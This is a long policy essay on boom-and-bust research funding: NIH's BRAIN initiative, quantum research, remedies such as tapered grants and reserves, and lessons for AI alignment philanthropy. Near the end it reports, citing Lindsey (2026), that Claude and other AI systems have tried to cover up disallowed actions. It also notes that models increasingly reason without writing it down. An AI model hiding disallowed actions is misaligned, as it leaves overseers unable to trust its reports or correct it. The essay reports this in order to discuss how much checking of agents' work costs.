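As of early December 2026, Congress has not made a final decision. A stopgap law funds the government until December 11, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels as still unsettled. In the spring, 150 organizations asked for $468 million for BRAIN, which would restore the base to its 2022 level.

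The House committee's bill falls well short of that. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*, a summary of the bill, confirms that it contains no Cures money for BRAIN, while NIH as a whole would get $100 million more than in 2026. In COSSA's table of institute funding, only one of the ten institutes that pay for BRAIN would get an increase, the neurology institute, which would receive $62 million more. If it spent the whole increase on BRAIN, the program would have about $296 million, less than in 2025. Anything more would have to come out of other research at the ten institutes.

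The mental health institute could have the hardest choice. The Senate's version of the 2026 budget split BRAIN's Cures money between the neurology and mental health institutes, $97.5 million each, according to FABBS's *Senate Advances Budgets for Health and Education Agencies* (2025). If NIH split the money that way, the mental health institute has lost $97.5 million, and the House bill would give it nothing extra.

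The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on November 16, which would raise NIH's budget by $500 million, according to AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026), a newsletter for biologists. That would leave more room to rescue BRAIN but would not guarantee it. In November 2024, Monica Bertagnolli, then the director of NIH, told a House committee that BRAIN and two other programs with Cures money must not end. Asked whether she was committed to them, she called them a high priority and said the agency faced "incredibly difficult decisions."

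### What BRAIN built and what needs more money

BRAIN had funded 1,575 grants by mid-2024. Its best-known products are atlases of the brain's cells. Scientists make these by measuring which genes are active in millions of individual cells and sorting the cells into types. A 2023 atlas of the whole mouse brain lists more than 5,000 types. BRAIN also paid for better ways to record from neurons and for viruses that carry genes into chosen cell types. The Transmitter describes how this work is used in more precise gene therapy and in implants that help people who have lost the ability to speak.

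These products need different amounts of support. Anyone can use a finished atlas, like the human genome, at little further cost. An archive of recordings needs servers, and staff to check what laboratories submit. BRAIN supports several archives, including DANDI, which holds recordings of neurons. If an archive loses its funding, its data may survive, but it will stop receiving new data and the old files will slowly become harder to use.

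Unfinished projects are the most exposed to funding cuts. The NIH BRAIN Initiative says it wants a "sustainable future" for three large efforts: a network making cell atlases, a program mapping the connections between neurons, and a collection of tools for reaching particular cells. It also plans to build up a newer program on how the brain controls behavior. The connection maps will need money for a long time. The complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain that scientists published in 2024 covers about 140,000 neurons, and a mouse brain has roughly 500 times as many.

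Miller told Askham that work on how these circuits and cell types function in the human brain is "what's really been shelved." He and most of the other scientists quoted about the cuts have an interest in the program, but they are also best placed to know which projects have stopped. Some of the work would have gone ahead without BRAIN. The Allen Institute in Seattle, which led much of the mouse atlas, was founded with a private fortune and had been making brain atlases for years before the program began.

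### The quantum law and the money that continued without it

The National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018 authorized spending at three agencies for fiscal years 2019 to 2023. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could receive up to $80 million a year. Each year, NSF could support up to five centers at $10 million each, and the Department of Energy up to five at $25 million each. These limits total about $1.3 billion over five years. The law also created an office, authorized until late 2029, to coordinate the agencies.

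An authorization is permission to spend, and Congress provides the money in separate yearly laws. It can also provide money without an authorization, as it did after 2023. Federal spending on quantum research had stopped growing by 2024, but at about $1.0 billion it was roughly the same as in 2022.

The Department of Energy's five centers have also continued past their first awards. In November 2025 the department renewed all of them for up to five years, for a total of $625 million. This matched the 2020 amount but was worth about a fifth less after inflation. The department committed only $125 million at first and made the rest depend on future budgets. This lets it support five centers at once without the initial drop in awards that NIH caused by paying early, but later budgets could cut the centers' funding.

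Congress has been slow to renew the law. A House committee approved a bill in 2023, but the full House never voted on it. Senators introduced another in January 2026, and Congress had not passed a renewal by June. An expired authorization makes a program easier to cut, because its supporters cannot point to an amount that Congress has endorsed. So far the lapse seems to have mattered less than the broad political support for quantum research.

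The White House's 2027 request, for example, would cut NSF's budget by 55 percent, to $3.96 billion, and concentrate the rest on a few priorities, including AI and quantum research, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation. The House bill would give NSF $7 billion and the Senate bill about $8.8 billion, so Congress is unlikely to accept the full cut.

### New jobs, new degrees and old work

Some of the spending in the quantum total was not new. The president signed the law almost three months into fiscal 2019, so most of the $456 million that agencies reported for that year must have gone to work they had already planned. The total also includes work on atomic clocks, which NIST's physicists had been building since the 1940s, long before anyone called a clock a quantum sensor. Clocks belong in the total because they depend on quantum physics, but including existing work makes the growth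 in spending since 2019 a better guide to the surge than the total.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison opened a master's program in quantum computing in 2019, and Harvard announced a doctorate in quantum science and engineering in 2021. A new degree is stronger evidence of a lasting field than a new label, but it may still consist largely of existing courses taught by existing professors. Measuring how much universities have expanded would require counting permanent posts and checking what the new professors worked on before.

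Private money now makes it hard to isolate the effect of the government's program. In September 2025, the quantum computer makers PsiQuantum and Quantinuum raised about $1.6 billion between them, more than all federal agencies reported spending on the field in 2024. Companies can employ people universities have trained but cannot keep, and they give the field support that does not depend on Congress.

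They may also leave universities short of teachers. And investors can lose interest all at once, as they did with AI companies in the 1980s. If that happened just as Congress was cutting spending, two sources of money would offer less protection than they seem to.

### Complaints of hype and technical progress

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1 and are easily disturbed. Sankar Das Sarma, a physicist at the University of Maryland who has worked on quantum computing for decades, argued in 2022 that the field had a hype problem. He considered the existing machines a great scientific achievement, but thought they were nowhere near solving a problem anyone outside the field cared about. He worried that start-ups were promising profits within a few years when the machines might take much longer.

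Critics got a new example in 2025 from a dispute over a chip announced by Microsoft. The company said the chip stored information in a new and unusually stable kind of qubit. *Nature* published the accompanying paper with a note in which its editors said the results were not evidence that the device contained the states such a qubit depends on.

Other results have been much firmer. The main obstacle to a useful quantum computer is that qubits are prone to errors, which engineers hope to correct by combining many unreliable qubits into a single reliable one. This works only if adding qubits removes more errors than it introduces. In December 2024, Google reported that its Willow chip had met this condition. Each time the researchers enlarged the group of qubits, its error rate fell by about half.

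The goal has also come closer. In 2019 Craig Gidney and another researcher estimated that breaking a common form of encryption would take 20 million unreliable qubits. In May 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million. Existing machines were still far smaller. Quantinuum's Helios, introduced in November 2025, had 98 qubits, though they were unusually accurate. Researchers at Caltech had trapped an array of 6,100 atoms that could serve as qubits, but had not yet used them as a computer.

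Das Sarma's complaint is compatible with this progress, because he objected to the dates by which companies promised useful products, and error correction can improve quickly without making those dates realistic. DARPA is now examining companies' plans to see whether any can build a quantum computer by 2033 worth more than it costs to run. This is a better check than a company's own announcements because the agency's reviewers look at the designs in detail.

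### What would count as lasting by 2030

Any outcome is easy to explain afterward, so the tests should be set now. A large budget in 2030 should not count in favor of either field, since it would show only that the special funding had continued.

| | Evidence that the field has lasted | Evidence that it has not |
|---|---|---|
| BRAIN: people | Scientists who won their first NIH grant from BRAIN are about as likely to run a neuroscience laboratory as similar scientists who won theirs elsewhere at NIH | They have left research at a clearly higher rate |
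| BRAIN: tools and data | Laboratories without BRAIN money regularly use the archives and tools, and another funder pays for their upkeep | Archives have stopped accepting data, or few outsiders use them |
| Quantum: people | Most new quantum professors hold permanent posts and still work on the subject after their first grants end | Many have returned to their earlier subjects |
| Quantum: money | The field keeps most of its researchers after a large fall in either public or private funding | Researchers leave quickly after such a fall |
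| Quantum: computing | A machine does a useful calculation that ordinary computers cannot match, and outsiders confirm it | Machines have grown, but nobody has found such a calculation |

For the first test, a few hundred scientists in each group would be enough to make a gap of ten percentage points unlikely to arise by chance. The comparison group matters because all American neuroscientists have had a difficult time since 2025, and many would have left regardless of BRAIN. If Congress restores the base to $468 million, the test will provide little evidence about survival without special funding, because most of the money will remain.

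The computing test covers only one product of the quantum program. The field could survive failing it, because better clocks and sensors do not need a million qubits. Failure would hurt the companies most, and in turn the graduates who expected to work for them.

Quantum research may not face a large drop in funding before 2030, in which case the fourth test will have no result. But the Department of Energy's renewed awards end around 2030, soon after the 2018 law's coordinating office is due to close. If the department does not renew a center again, what has happened to its staff, equipment and users a few years later will be better evidence than anything now available. NSF's engineering centers are a useful comparison, since most kept operating after their awards ended, but with less money and fewer professors.

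## Funding designs meant to soften boom and bust

NSF gave its engineering centers two years of shrinking payments before their awards ended. Economists and senior scientists have proposed many other ways to keep a surge from ending in a crash. Researchers have measured much of the harm these remedies are supposed to prevent, but have seldom tested the remedies. The evidence is best for making data free to use, and there is a fairly good case for bridge grants, which support laboratories between awards.

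| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual growth toward a target | Rapid growth that suddenly stops | Argument and simulation |
| Tapered ending, announced in advance | Funding cliff | Argument and a few cases |
| Moving a temporary program into base funding | Funding cliff | Argument and a few cases |
| Bridge grants | Gaps between awards | Measured harm from gaps; little evidence on the grants |
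| Reserves and endowments | Swings in the number of new grants | Argument and simulation |
| University co-payment of salaries | Hiring on the strength of expected grants | Argument alone |
| Permanent staff scientists | Training more people than the field can employ | Mostly argument |
| Awards reserved for newcomers | Losing young scientists when money is short | Measured, with mixed results |
| Shared tools and data | Losing a program's results when it ends | Measured for free data; argument for tools |

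### Growing toward a level that can last

Freeman and Van Reenen want Congress to replace the goal of "doubling" with a target ratio of research spending to gross domestic product (GDP), approached smoothly. American research spending, public and private, was 2.6 percent of GDP in 2005. If the economy grows by 4 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, research spending would have to grow by about 5.5 percent a year to reach 3 percent of GDP in ten years, then by 4 percent a year to stay there. Universities could handle that slowdown much more easily than the drop in annual growth from about 15 percent to 3 percent that followed the NIH doubling.

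The argument depends on adjustment costs rising faster than growth, which is plausible but unmeasured for NIH. A target also doesn't guarantee the spending. The European Union adopted a goal of 3 percent, but its large member countries stayed far below even the American level. A national ratio is also little help in deciding how much one field should get.

In *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*, Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014) made the more modest proposal that Congress and the president publish a five-year spending plan for science and update it with each annual budget. (One of the four authors, Harold Varmus, was director of NIH when the doubling began.) The plan would not bind anyone, so it would help only if universities believed it.

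Steady growth would not necessarily make grants easier to win, because applications can grow faster than awards, as they did during the NIH doubling. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) notes that success rates also fell after the 2009 stimulus, when applications grew more than the budget.

### The same $100 million on two schedules

Suppose a foundation has $100 million for a new field and a research post costs $200,000 a year. If universities have to spend the money within two years, they can fill 250 posts, all of which end at the same time. The foundation could instead start 25 five-year posts in each of the first four years:

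| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts, two-year plan | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Posts, eight-year plan | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Cost of eight-year plan | $5m | $10m | $15m | $20m | $20m | $15m | $10m | $5m |

Each plan pays for 500 person-years of work. The eight-year plan fully funds 100 five-year posts, and no more than 25 end in any one year. The two-year plan supports 250 people but funds none of them for five years, and universities would need another $150 million to keep them all that long.

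The slower plan gives fewer people a start, and by the end of the second year it has paid for only 75 years of work instead of 500. The example ignores inflation, which the foundation might offset by investing its unspent money.

The foundation could also pay out the whole sum within two years but let universities spend it over a longer period. The universities could then start 50 five-year posts in each of the first two years and fund all 100 for their full terms. But the foundation would find it harder to stop funding work that had failed.

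### Ending a program or making it permanent

The eight-year plan tapers funding at the end, which gives people time to find other work or other funders. NSF's engineering centers are the closest thing to a test of this design. Most survived with less money, but all their awards were supposed to taper, so we can't tell whether an abrupt ending would have been worse. A taper also has a drawback: people may start leaving as soon as the decline begins, and those with the best alternatives will probably leave first.

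Advance notice helps only if the rest of the budget is predictable. A DARPA team knows roughly when its program will end. BRAIN's scientists knew the Cures Act schedule, but not how much base funding Congress would provide.

A funder that wants a program to last can move it into base funding gradually, so that permanent money is in place before the temporary money runs out. The NIH genome institute is encouraging because it has continued for more than twenty years after its original project ended, but it is only one case, and it had a permanent budget from early on.

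Permanent programs are hard to close. Alberts and colleagues want every new program and large team project to have a sunset provision, a date on which it ends unless the funder renews it, because people who depend on a program will defend it whether or not it is still useful. A funder can let the research program end and keep only its archives, instruments and a few permanent posts by moving them into the regular budget.

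### Bridge grants for laboratories between awards

The harm from funding gaps is well measured. In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) studied laboratories whose R01 grants were renewed by NIH, some more than 30 days late. Laboratories with a late renewal and only one R01 spent about half as much as similar laboratories over 16 months, and 96 percent less in the worst month. Spending barely changed where the principal investigator had several grants.

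Tham and colleagues found that more than 20 percent of renewed R01s had such a gap. About half of the people pushed out of American employment by a gap seem to have left the country for good. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20 percent less than similar people in laboratories without a gap. These laboratories all got their grants eventually, so a short loan could have covered the gap. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that universities were not covering even a month or two.

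There is much less evidence that bridge grants prevent these losses. *Results of a portfolio approach to intramural research funding at an academic medical center* (Swaminathan, David and colleagues, 2020) describes a program at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston for researchers whose R01 applications had missed NIH's cutoff. Between 2010 and 2017 the hospital made 93 awards of about $50,000 each, for a total of $4.5 million. The hospital could not calculate a return on its research awards because it had too little data from recipients and a few extreme results distorted the figures.

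An award of $50,000 is also small, about an eighth of the average new R01 in 2007. It might pay one postdoc for a while, but it would not sustain a laboratory. A university administrator told Tham that internal money was generally harder to get for staff than for other expenses, although staff are what a laboratory is most likely to lose.

Freeman and Van Reenen propose adding a "stabilization" payment to each grant, which the university would have to save as bridge funding for researchers who lose support when budgets level off. If a university receives $100 million a year in grants, an extra 3 percent would give it $15 million after five years, enough to keep 50 laboratories going for a year at $300,000 each. Funders would award about 3 percent fewer grants in the good years. Freeman and Van Reenen admit it is difficult to predict how well this would work.

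Bridge grants suit a delay in funding better than a lasting shortage. Competition for grants did not ease after 2003, so many laboratories would have used up their bridge funding without winning a new grant. A good test of bridge grants would compare laboratories that barely won one with those that barely missed, and check how many of their staff were still in research five years later.

### Reserves and endowments

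A reserve can carry a whole agency through lean years, much as a bridge grant carries a lab between grants. Gomez Diaz and colleagues simulated an NIH that received the same doubled budget but increased its number of grants only at a steady pace and saved the rest of the money. In the simulation, success rates stayed fairly stable after the doubling, and research activity kept growing.

The real NIH could not have done this, because the law requires it to spend nearly all its money in the year it receives it. Even if Congress changed the law, a large reserve would tempt legislators to cut the agency's next budget by the same amount. Saving also means turning down good projects today.

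Freeman and Van Reenen suggest a fund outside the annual budget that would pay for basic research at a steady rate. The government would finance it by reducing the tax credits it gives companies for research. But they also cite considerable evidence that these credits affect how much research companies do, so reducing them might mean companies do less.

An endowment is steadier still, because the funder spends only the investment income. If that income is 4 percent a year, $100 million would support 20 of the posts in the earlier example indefinitely. But it would take 25 years to fund as much work as either of the other plans would in eight years or less.

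### Who pays salaries, and for what kind of job

Universities expand too easily when outside grants pay the salaries. If a professor earns $200,000, all from NIH grants, and her university's indirect cost rate is 50 percent, the grants bring in $300,000 for her salary and the related overhead. If NIH paid only half her salary, the university would receive $150,000 and still owe her $200,000, so it would be more cautious about hiring her.

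Alberts and colleagues recommend phasing out full salary support over about ten years, along with indirect costs on faculty salaries and full reimbursement for building loans. The economist Paula Stephan also supports a cap on salaries charged to grants, according to *The troubling state of US biomedical research*, an article from the laboratory medicine association ADLM. The logic is sound, but only argument supports the idea so far. These changes would probably be hardest on medical schools with little income besides grants, and rich universities might hire the people those schools let go.

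Alberts and colleagues also want laboratories to employ more permanent staff scientists and fewer trainees. A laboratory with six trainees who each stay five years trains 36 people in 30 years, most of whom will need jobs elsewhere. With three trainees and three permanent scientists, it trains 18. If a staff scientist costs 50 percent more than a trainee, the payroll rises by 25 percent. Alberts and colleagues accept that research would become more expensive and laboratories smaller.

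Tham and colleagues' results give this idea some support. Funding gaps had no measurable effect on whether faculty kept working, while students and postdocs became 6.1 percentage points more likely to drop out of American employment. But non-faculty staff also lost earnings. A permanent job protects a scientist only if the university guarantees the salary, and many staff scientists are paid from grants.

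Training fewer people also has a drawback. In a simulation by Gomez Diaz and colleagues, halving the share of students that grants supported during the doubling improved success rates a little but reduced the total amount of research. According to *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US*, about 30 scientific leaders who discussed Alberts and colleagues' ideas agreed about the problems but not the solutions, and cutting the number of doctoral students was especially controversial.

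### Awards reserved for newcomers

NIH gives priority to "early stage investigators," who finished their training within the past ten years and have never won a major NIH grant. NIH (2026) reports how they and others did when new awards fell sharply in 2025, partly because the agency was paying for more grants upfront:

| Applicants for new R01-type grants | Funded in 2024 | Funded in 2025 | Change in number funded |
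|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage investigators | 26.1% | 18.9% | −20% |
| Other newcomers | 15.8% | 10.0% | −33% |
| Previously funded, about to run out of money | 23.9% | 16.9% | −23% |
| Previously funded, with money for next year | 27.3% | 19.6% | −23% |

Early stage investigators did nearly as well as established scientists in both years. In 2006, by contrast, 16.6 percent of first-time applicants won a grant, compared with 29.5 percent of those with earlier funding. The 2006 figures include renewals, which are easier to win, so they exaggerate the improvement. But the priority did not protect young scientists from the shortage, since their chances fell by about the same proportion as everyone else's. Newcomers past the ten-year limit lost the most.

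There is some evidence that awards for newcomers help their careers. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* compared winners of an early-career award at Harvard with unsuccessful applicants who had also stayed in research. Later, 72 percent of the winners and 58 percent of the others received NIH funding. The winners were not clearly more likely to win research grants such as R01s, and they published at about the same rate. Because reviewers had chosen the winners for their promise, the award may explain only part of the difference in NIH funding.

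NIH runs a much larger program, the K99/R00, which supports postdocs while they look for a faculty job and then helps them set up a laboratory. *Analysis of NIH K99/R00 awards and the career progression of awardees* reports that the program makes about 230 awards a year and costs up to $250 million a year. About 89 percent of winners reach the second stage. That rate is high, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many would have become professors anyway.

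*Five suggestions for substantial NIH reforms* objects that NIH has no plan for what happens when a newcomer's first grant runs out. The 2025 figures support this objection, because scientists about to lose their funding did worse than early stage investigators. Funders who reserve many first grants for newcomers during a surge should therefore also set aside money for their second grants.

### Shared tools and data

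A funder can also accept that many people will leave and make sure that others can use their work. This remedy has the strongest measured support, since Williams found that Celera's restrictions on the genes it sequenced reduced later research and product development. The main cost is maintaining an archive.

The case for shared instruments is weaker, because nobody has compared them in the same way with instruments owned by a single laboratory, and because instruments are expensive to maintain and replace. Alberts and colleagues propose putting staff scientists in charge of shared facilities, which would add salaries to the cost. Shared tools and data also do not replace a postdoc's salary when it ends.

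### Why legislatures rarely adopt these designs

In a talk on American research funding, Teitelbaum argued that boom-and-bust cycles do the most harm to trainees and early-career scientists. He has counted five such cycles since the Second World War. *Falling Behind?*, a Physics Today review of his book on the subject, says he wants stable funding awarded through peer review.

Congress struggles to provide stable funding because it sets budgets every year and cannot bind future Congresses. A doubling is also easier to promote than a ratio that rises slowly for a decade, and the politicians who announce it may be out of office when the growth stops. Universities, disease advocacy groups and government agencies all gain from a surge, as a Cato Institute review of Teitelbaum's book points out, so they have little reason to ask for a smaller one.

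Scientists have not pressed hard for reform either. Pickett (2015) found more than 250 suggestions in nine reports published since 2012 and noted that many earlier recommendations had never led to action. Alberts and colleagues think this is mainly because the present system benefits established scientists, who have the most influence, and because it has produced great science.

A foundation has fewer of these problems. It can set aside the full $100 million on the first day, put the eight-year schedule in its grant agreements, and keep a reserve without asking a legislature. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research, gives scientists longer support than an R01 and more freedom to change direction. Tham describes a study that found the institute's scientists were more likely to produce influential papers and explore new subjects. But the institute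 picks outstanding people and spends a lot on each, so its model would be hard to extend to everyone.

Foundations can also change their minds, and their assets can fall in a market crash. A promise of eight years of funding is much safer if the foundation has already set the money aside than if it expects to pay from future income.

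## What carries over to AI alignment funding

Foundations can avoid many of the problems that keep legislatures from funding science steadily. One large philanthropic funder of AI alignment is now raising its spending much faster than NIH's budget grew during the doubling. The historical cases give it good reasons to worry about hiring, relabeling and a sudden end to the money, but they don't show that it should grow slowly. How fast it should grow depends mostly on how much more useful a year of alignment research is now than it will be later, and we can't learn that from the history of biomedicine.

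### Who pays for alignment research

The UK AI Security Institute defines alignment research as the study of how to build and use AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. This research includes methods for training models, tests for dangerous behavior, and interpretability.

The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. These totals exceed actual spending because many of the grants last for several years. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for two years of work at Redwood Research, a technical laboratory.

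Government programs are much smaller. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, up to £1 million each. Companies provided part of this money. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026).

Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropy, invited proposals in 2026 for one- to three-year projects costing up to $5 million. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a commitment of at least $1 billion over a year, but that money must also cover medical research, jobs and other programs.

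AI companies also employ their own alignment researchers. The companies' spending on this work is hard to compare with grants because the same team may also be improving the product. For example, Anthropic's alignment team also works on the persona of its Claude models, according to the company's *Alignment* page.

### A surge that depends on AI companies' share prices

A much larger surge may follow. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. In October 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) noted that Anthropic's filing called the pledge voluntary and revocable. When the company went public in November, the pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The founders have not decided who will get the money, and they may have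 to wait up to a year before they can sell the shares.

Alignment might receive very little of the $112 billion, but 1 percent of it would be $1.1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit in all of 2026.

Anthropic and its employees have promised more shares to charity, and the value of those promises moves with the share price. Canelakes calculates that the promised shares lost about $12 billion in value between a Thursday and the following Monday. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) had already linked the next wave of safety funding to AI companies' stock market listings.

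Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose around 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited Claude's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several of the field's other big donors also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, the field has fewer independent funders than it seems to, and one crash could make them all cut funding sharply at once.

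Another commenter suggested that this might be acceptable, because safety funding would be worth much less in that world. That argument is reasonable if the crash happens because AI progress has stalled, but less reassuring if a government shuts down one company and others carry on. Donors can reduce the risk by selling shares early and holding the money in reserve.

### Whether alignment funding should grow slowly

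The NIH doubling and the freeze after it hurt many careers, but nobody has shown that a slower rise would have produced more science. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that rapid surges waste money, and so a weak reason to grow alignment funding slowly. The case for slow growth also depends on the assumption that research done later will be about as useful as research done now. Coefficient Giving rejects that assumption, because the head of its AI safety grantmaking thinks AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years.

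The imaginary field of 100 researchers used earlier for the NIH doubling can help here. The funder still wants 120, and the adjustment cost is still the square of each year's growth, so one unit is the disruption from adding one researcher in one year. Now suppose alignment research stops being useful after five years, because by then developers have either solved the problem or lost the chance to:

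| | Two-year plan | Five-year plan | Ten-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra researchers in years 1 to 5 | 10, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Extra researcher-years before the deadline | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Adjustment cost before the deadline | 200 | 80 | 20 |

The two-year plan produces 60 more researcher-years than the ten-year plan and costs 180 more units. The surge is therefore better than slow growth if each extra researcher-year is worth more than 3 units beyond the researcher's salary.

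Even if slow growth is a mistake, the fastest growth may not be best, because a funder can also choose a plan in between. The five-year plan beats the ten-year plan if an extra researcher-year is worth more than 2 units, but the two-year plan beats the five-year plan only if it is worth more than 4. A funder who puts the value at 3 should choose the five-year plan.

In this model, a closer deadline makes the surge harder to justify because the field has less time to use the people it rushed to hire. With only three years left, each extra researcher-year must be worth about 5 units for the two-year plan to beat the ten-year plan. A closer deadline favors the surge only if it also makes each year of work before the deadline valuable enough to outweigh this effect.

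The calculation makes two assumptions that favor the surge. It treats every year before the deadline as equally useful, although a finding in year five may come too late to be applied. If later work builds on earlier work, however, this assumption undervalues the surge. The calculation also treats newcomers as being as productive as existing researchers. If they are half as productive, the 60 researcher-years are worth only 30, and the bar doubles to 6 units. I expect the quality of newcomers to matter more than the exact deadline, since a field that hires quickly has fewer experienced people to supervise each newcomer.

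The workforce in the example also grows by only about 10 percent a year. If a field of 100 doubled in one year, the adjustment cost under the same formula would be 10,000 units, or 20 for each extra researcher-year before the deadline. Coefficient Giving's commitments are growing faster than that, but the workforce need not grow as fast, because some of the money pays for computing and higher salaries.

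Coefficient Giving also wants to grow now so that organizations are ready if a lot of new money arrives. This is an argument for smoother growth. Adding 20 researchers when the money arrives would cost 400 units, while adding 10 now and 10 later would cost 200. But if the money never arrives, the funder will have to support the larger field alone.

### Competing with AI companies for researchers

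Biologists who lost their NIH grants after 2003 often had few good alternatives. Alignment researchers usually know how to train and test large AI models, a skill companies will pay for, so a funding cliff is less likely to ruin their careers. The field could still lose people, because a researcher who leaves a nonprofit to improve a company's product no longer works on alignment. And if AI share prices crash, companies may stop hiring at the same time as donors stop giving.

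Competition with industry is another reason to expect the number of researchers to grow more slowly than funding. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to consider higher salaries so they can compete for the best candidates. Suppose a group of nonprofits spends $100 million a year on 200 researchers at $500,000 each. Its budget then rises to $150 million, but it has to pay everyone $600,000 to attract more researchers. It can now employ 250 people, which is 25 percent more researchers for 50 percent more money. If 30 of the 50 recruits come from companies' alignment teams, the total number of alignment researchers has risen by only 20.

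Moving people between employers can still be useful if they do better or more independent work in the new job. Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute when it was seeking partners for the Alignment Project, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. He was already working on alignment, so the grant's value depends on what he can do with a larger team.

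A funder can avoid some of this bidding by recruiting from more distant fields. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Many mathematicians would have to move much farther from their current research than the biomedical scientists Myers studied, so they could be expensive to attract. But the institute, like NIH's targeted calls, needs only a few good people to accept.

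### Computing power as a main cost

Much of the money in a biomedical surge became salaries, but in AI research, computing can cost more than employing the researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used as much as $23,000 a day.

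The lesson about adjustment costs applies less to computing, because a laboratory can rent more computing power within days and stop when the money runs out, without dismissing anyone. Ten researchers who get an extra $5 million for computing may be able to run experiments they could not run before, without first training a student. At some point, though, they will run out of time to design experiments and interpret them.

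Rapid growth in the use of AI agents can make it harder to plan computing budgets for alignment research. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) measured how fast researchers' use of agents was growing there. If an alignment group's needs grew at that pace, a computing budget that met them when the group applied for funding would be an eighth of what it needed three months later.

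Computing costs also make the lessons about concentration and sharing more important. A small grant goes less far when the project needs a lot of computing. The Alignment Project partly addresses this with up to £5 million in cloud computing credits alongside its grants, as DIGIT reported. Nanotechnology's surge left microscopes that other laboratories could use. Rented computing time leaves only its results, so other people will have to pay for the same computation again if the researchers don't release their data, code and trained models.

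### AI agents as an extra supply of labor

To get more research done quickly, a funder used to have to hire trained people from elsewhere or get the people it had to do more. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are now a third option. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

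Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and can hand half of that work to agents. At the October rate, the agents would complete 9.2 of those 20 hours. After spending 4 hours checking their work, she would save 5.2 hours. A field of 100 such researchers would gain the equivalent of about 15 more, most of the 20 that the funder in the earlier example wanted to hire. At the March rate, she would save only 0.6 hours, and the field would gain the equivalent of one or two researchers.

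This weakens the lesson that research labor can grow only as fast as universities train scientists, though how much depends on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. OpenAI's figures also come from a company's AI research, and alignment researchers may have to check agents more carefully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions. If checking takes 8 hours instead of 4, the gain in the example falls from 15 researchers to 3.

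It's harder to say whether agents make a hiring surge more or less worthwhile. If agents can replace the people a funder would have hired, the funder avoids the adjustment cost. But if good judgment about what to study is the bottleneck, each experienced researcher becomes more valuable, because agents let her direct more work. Both could happen at once, with agents taking over short tasks that a newcomer would have learned from. That would strengthen the lesson about young scientists, because a funder that spends on senior people and agents could get more research this year but have too few people able to supervise it in five years.

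### Priorities that change during a grant

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has turned toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so developers need other ways to see what the models are doing. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

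A doctoral student who joined the field to pursue the older approach could find that two of its leading teams had moved on before she finished. A three-year grant lasts at least twice as long as the period in which Anthropic's team hopes to see results. These short timescales strengthen the case for funding good people for several years and letting them change direction, rather than the popular remedy of long, predictable funding if it also fixes the topic.

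Changes like this may be easy, because a researcher who switches from mapping a model's parts to monitoring its hidden reasoning still studies the inside of neural networks. It would be harder for someone whose grant requires her to finish the original plan. DARPA solves that problem by letting managers stop work that no longer looks useful, but a manager can also abandon work too quickly to follow a fashion. Two teams changing course doesn't prove that the older approach was wrong, and a funder outside the companies may be the only one willing to keep paying for it.

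With rapid change, how long a field lasts is also a worse measure of success, because tools may go out of date quickly, as the software from DARPA's Explainable AI program did. A method that helps developers catch one dangerous model in 2027 could justify its cost even if nobody uses it in 2030.

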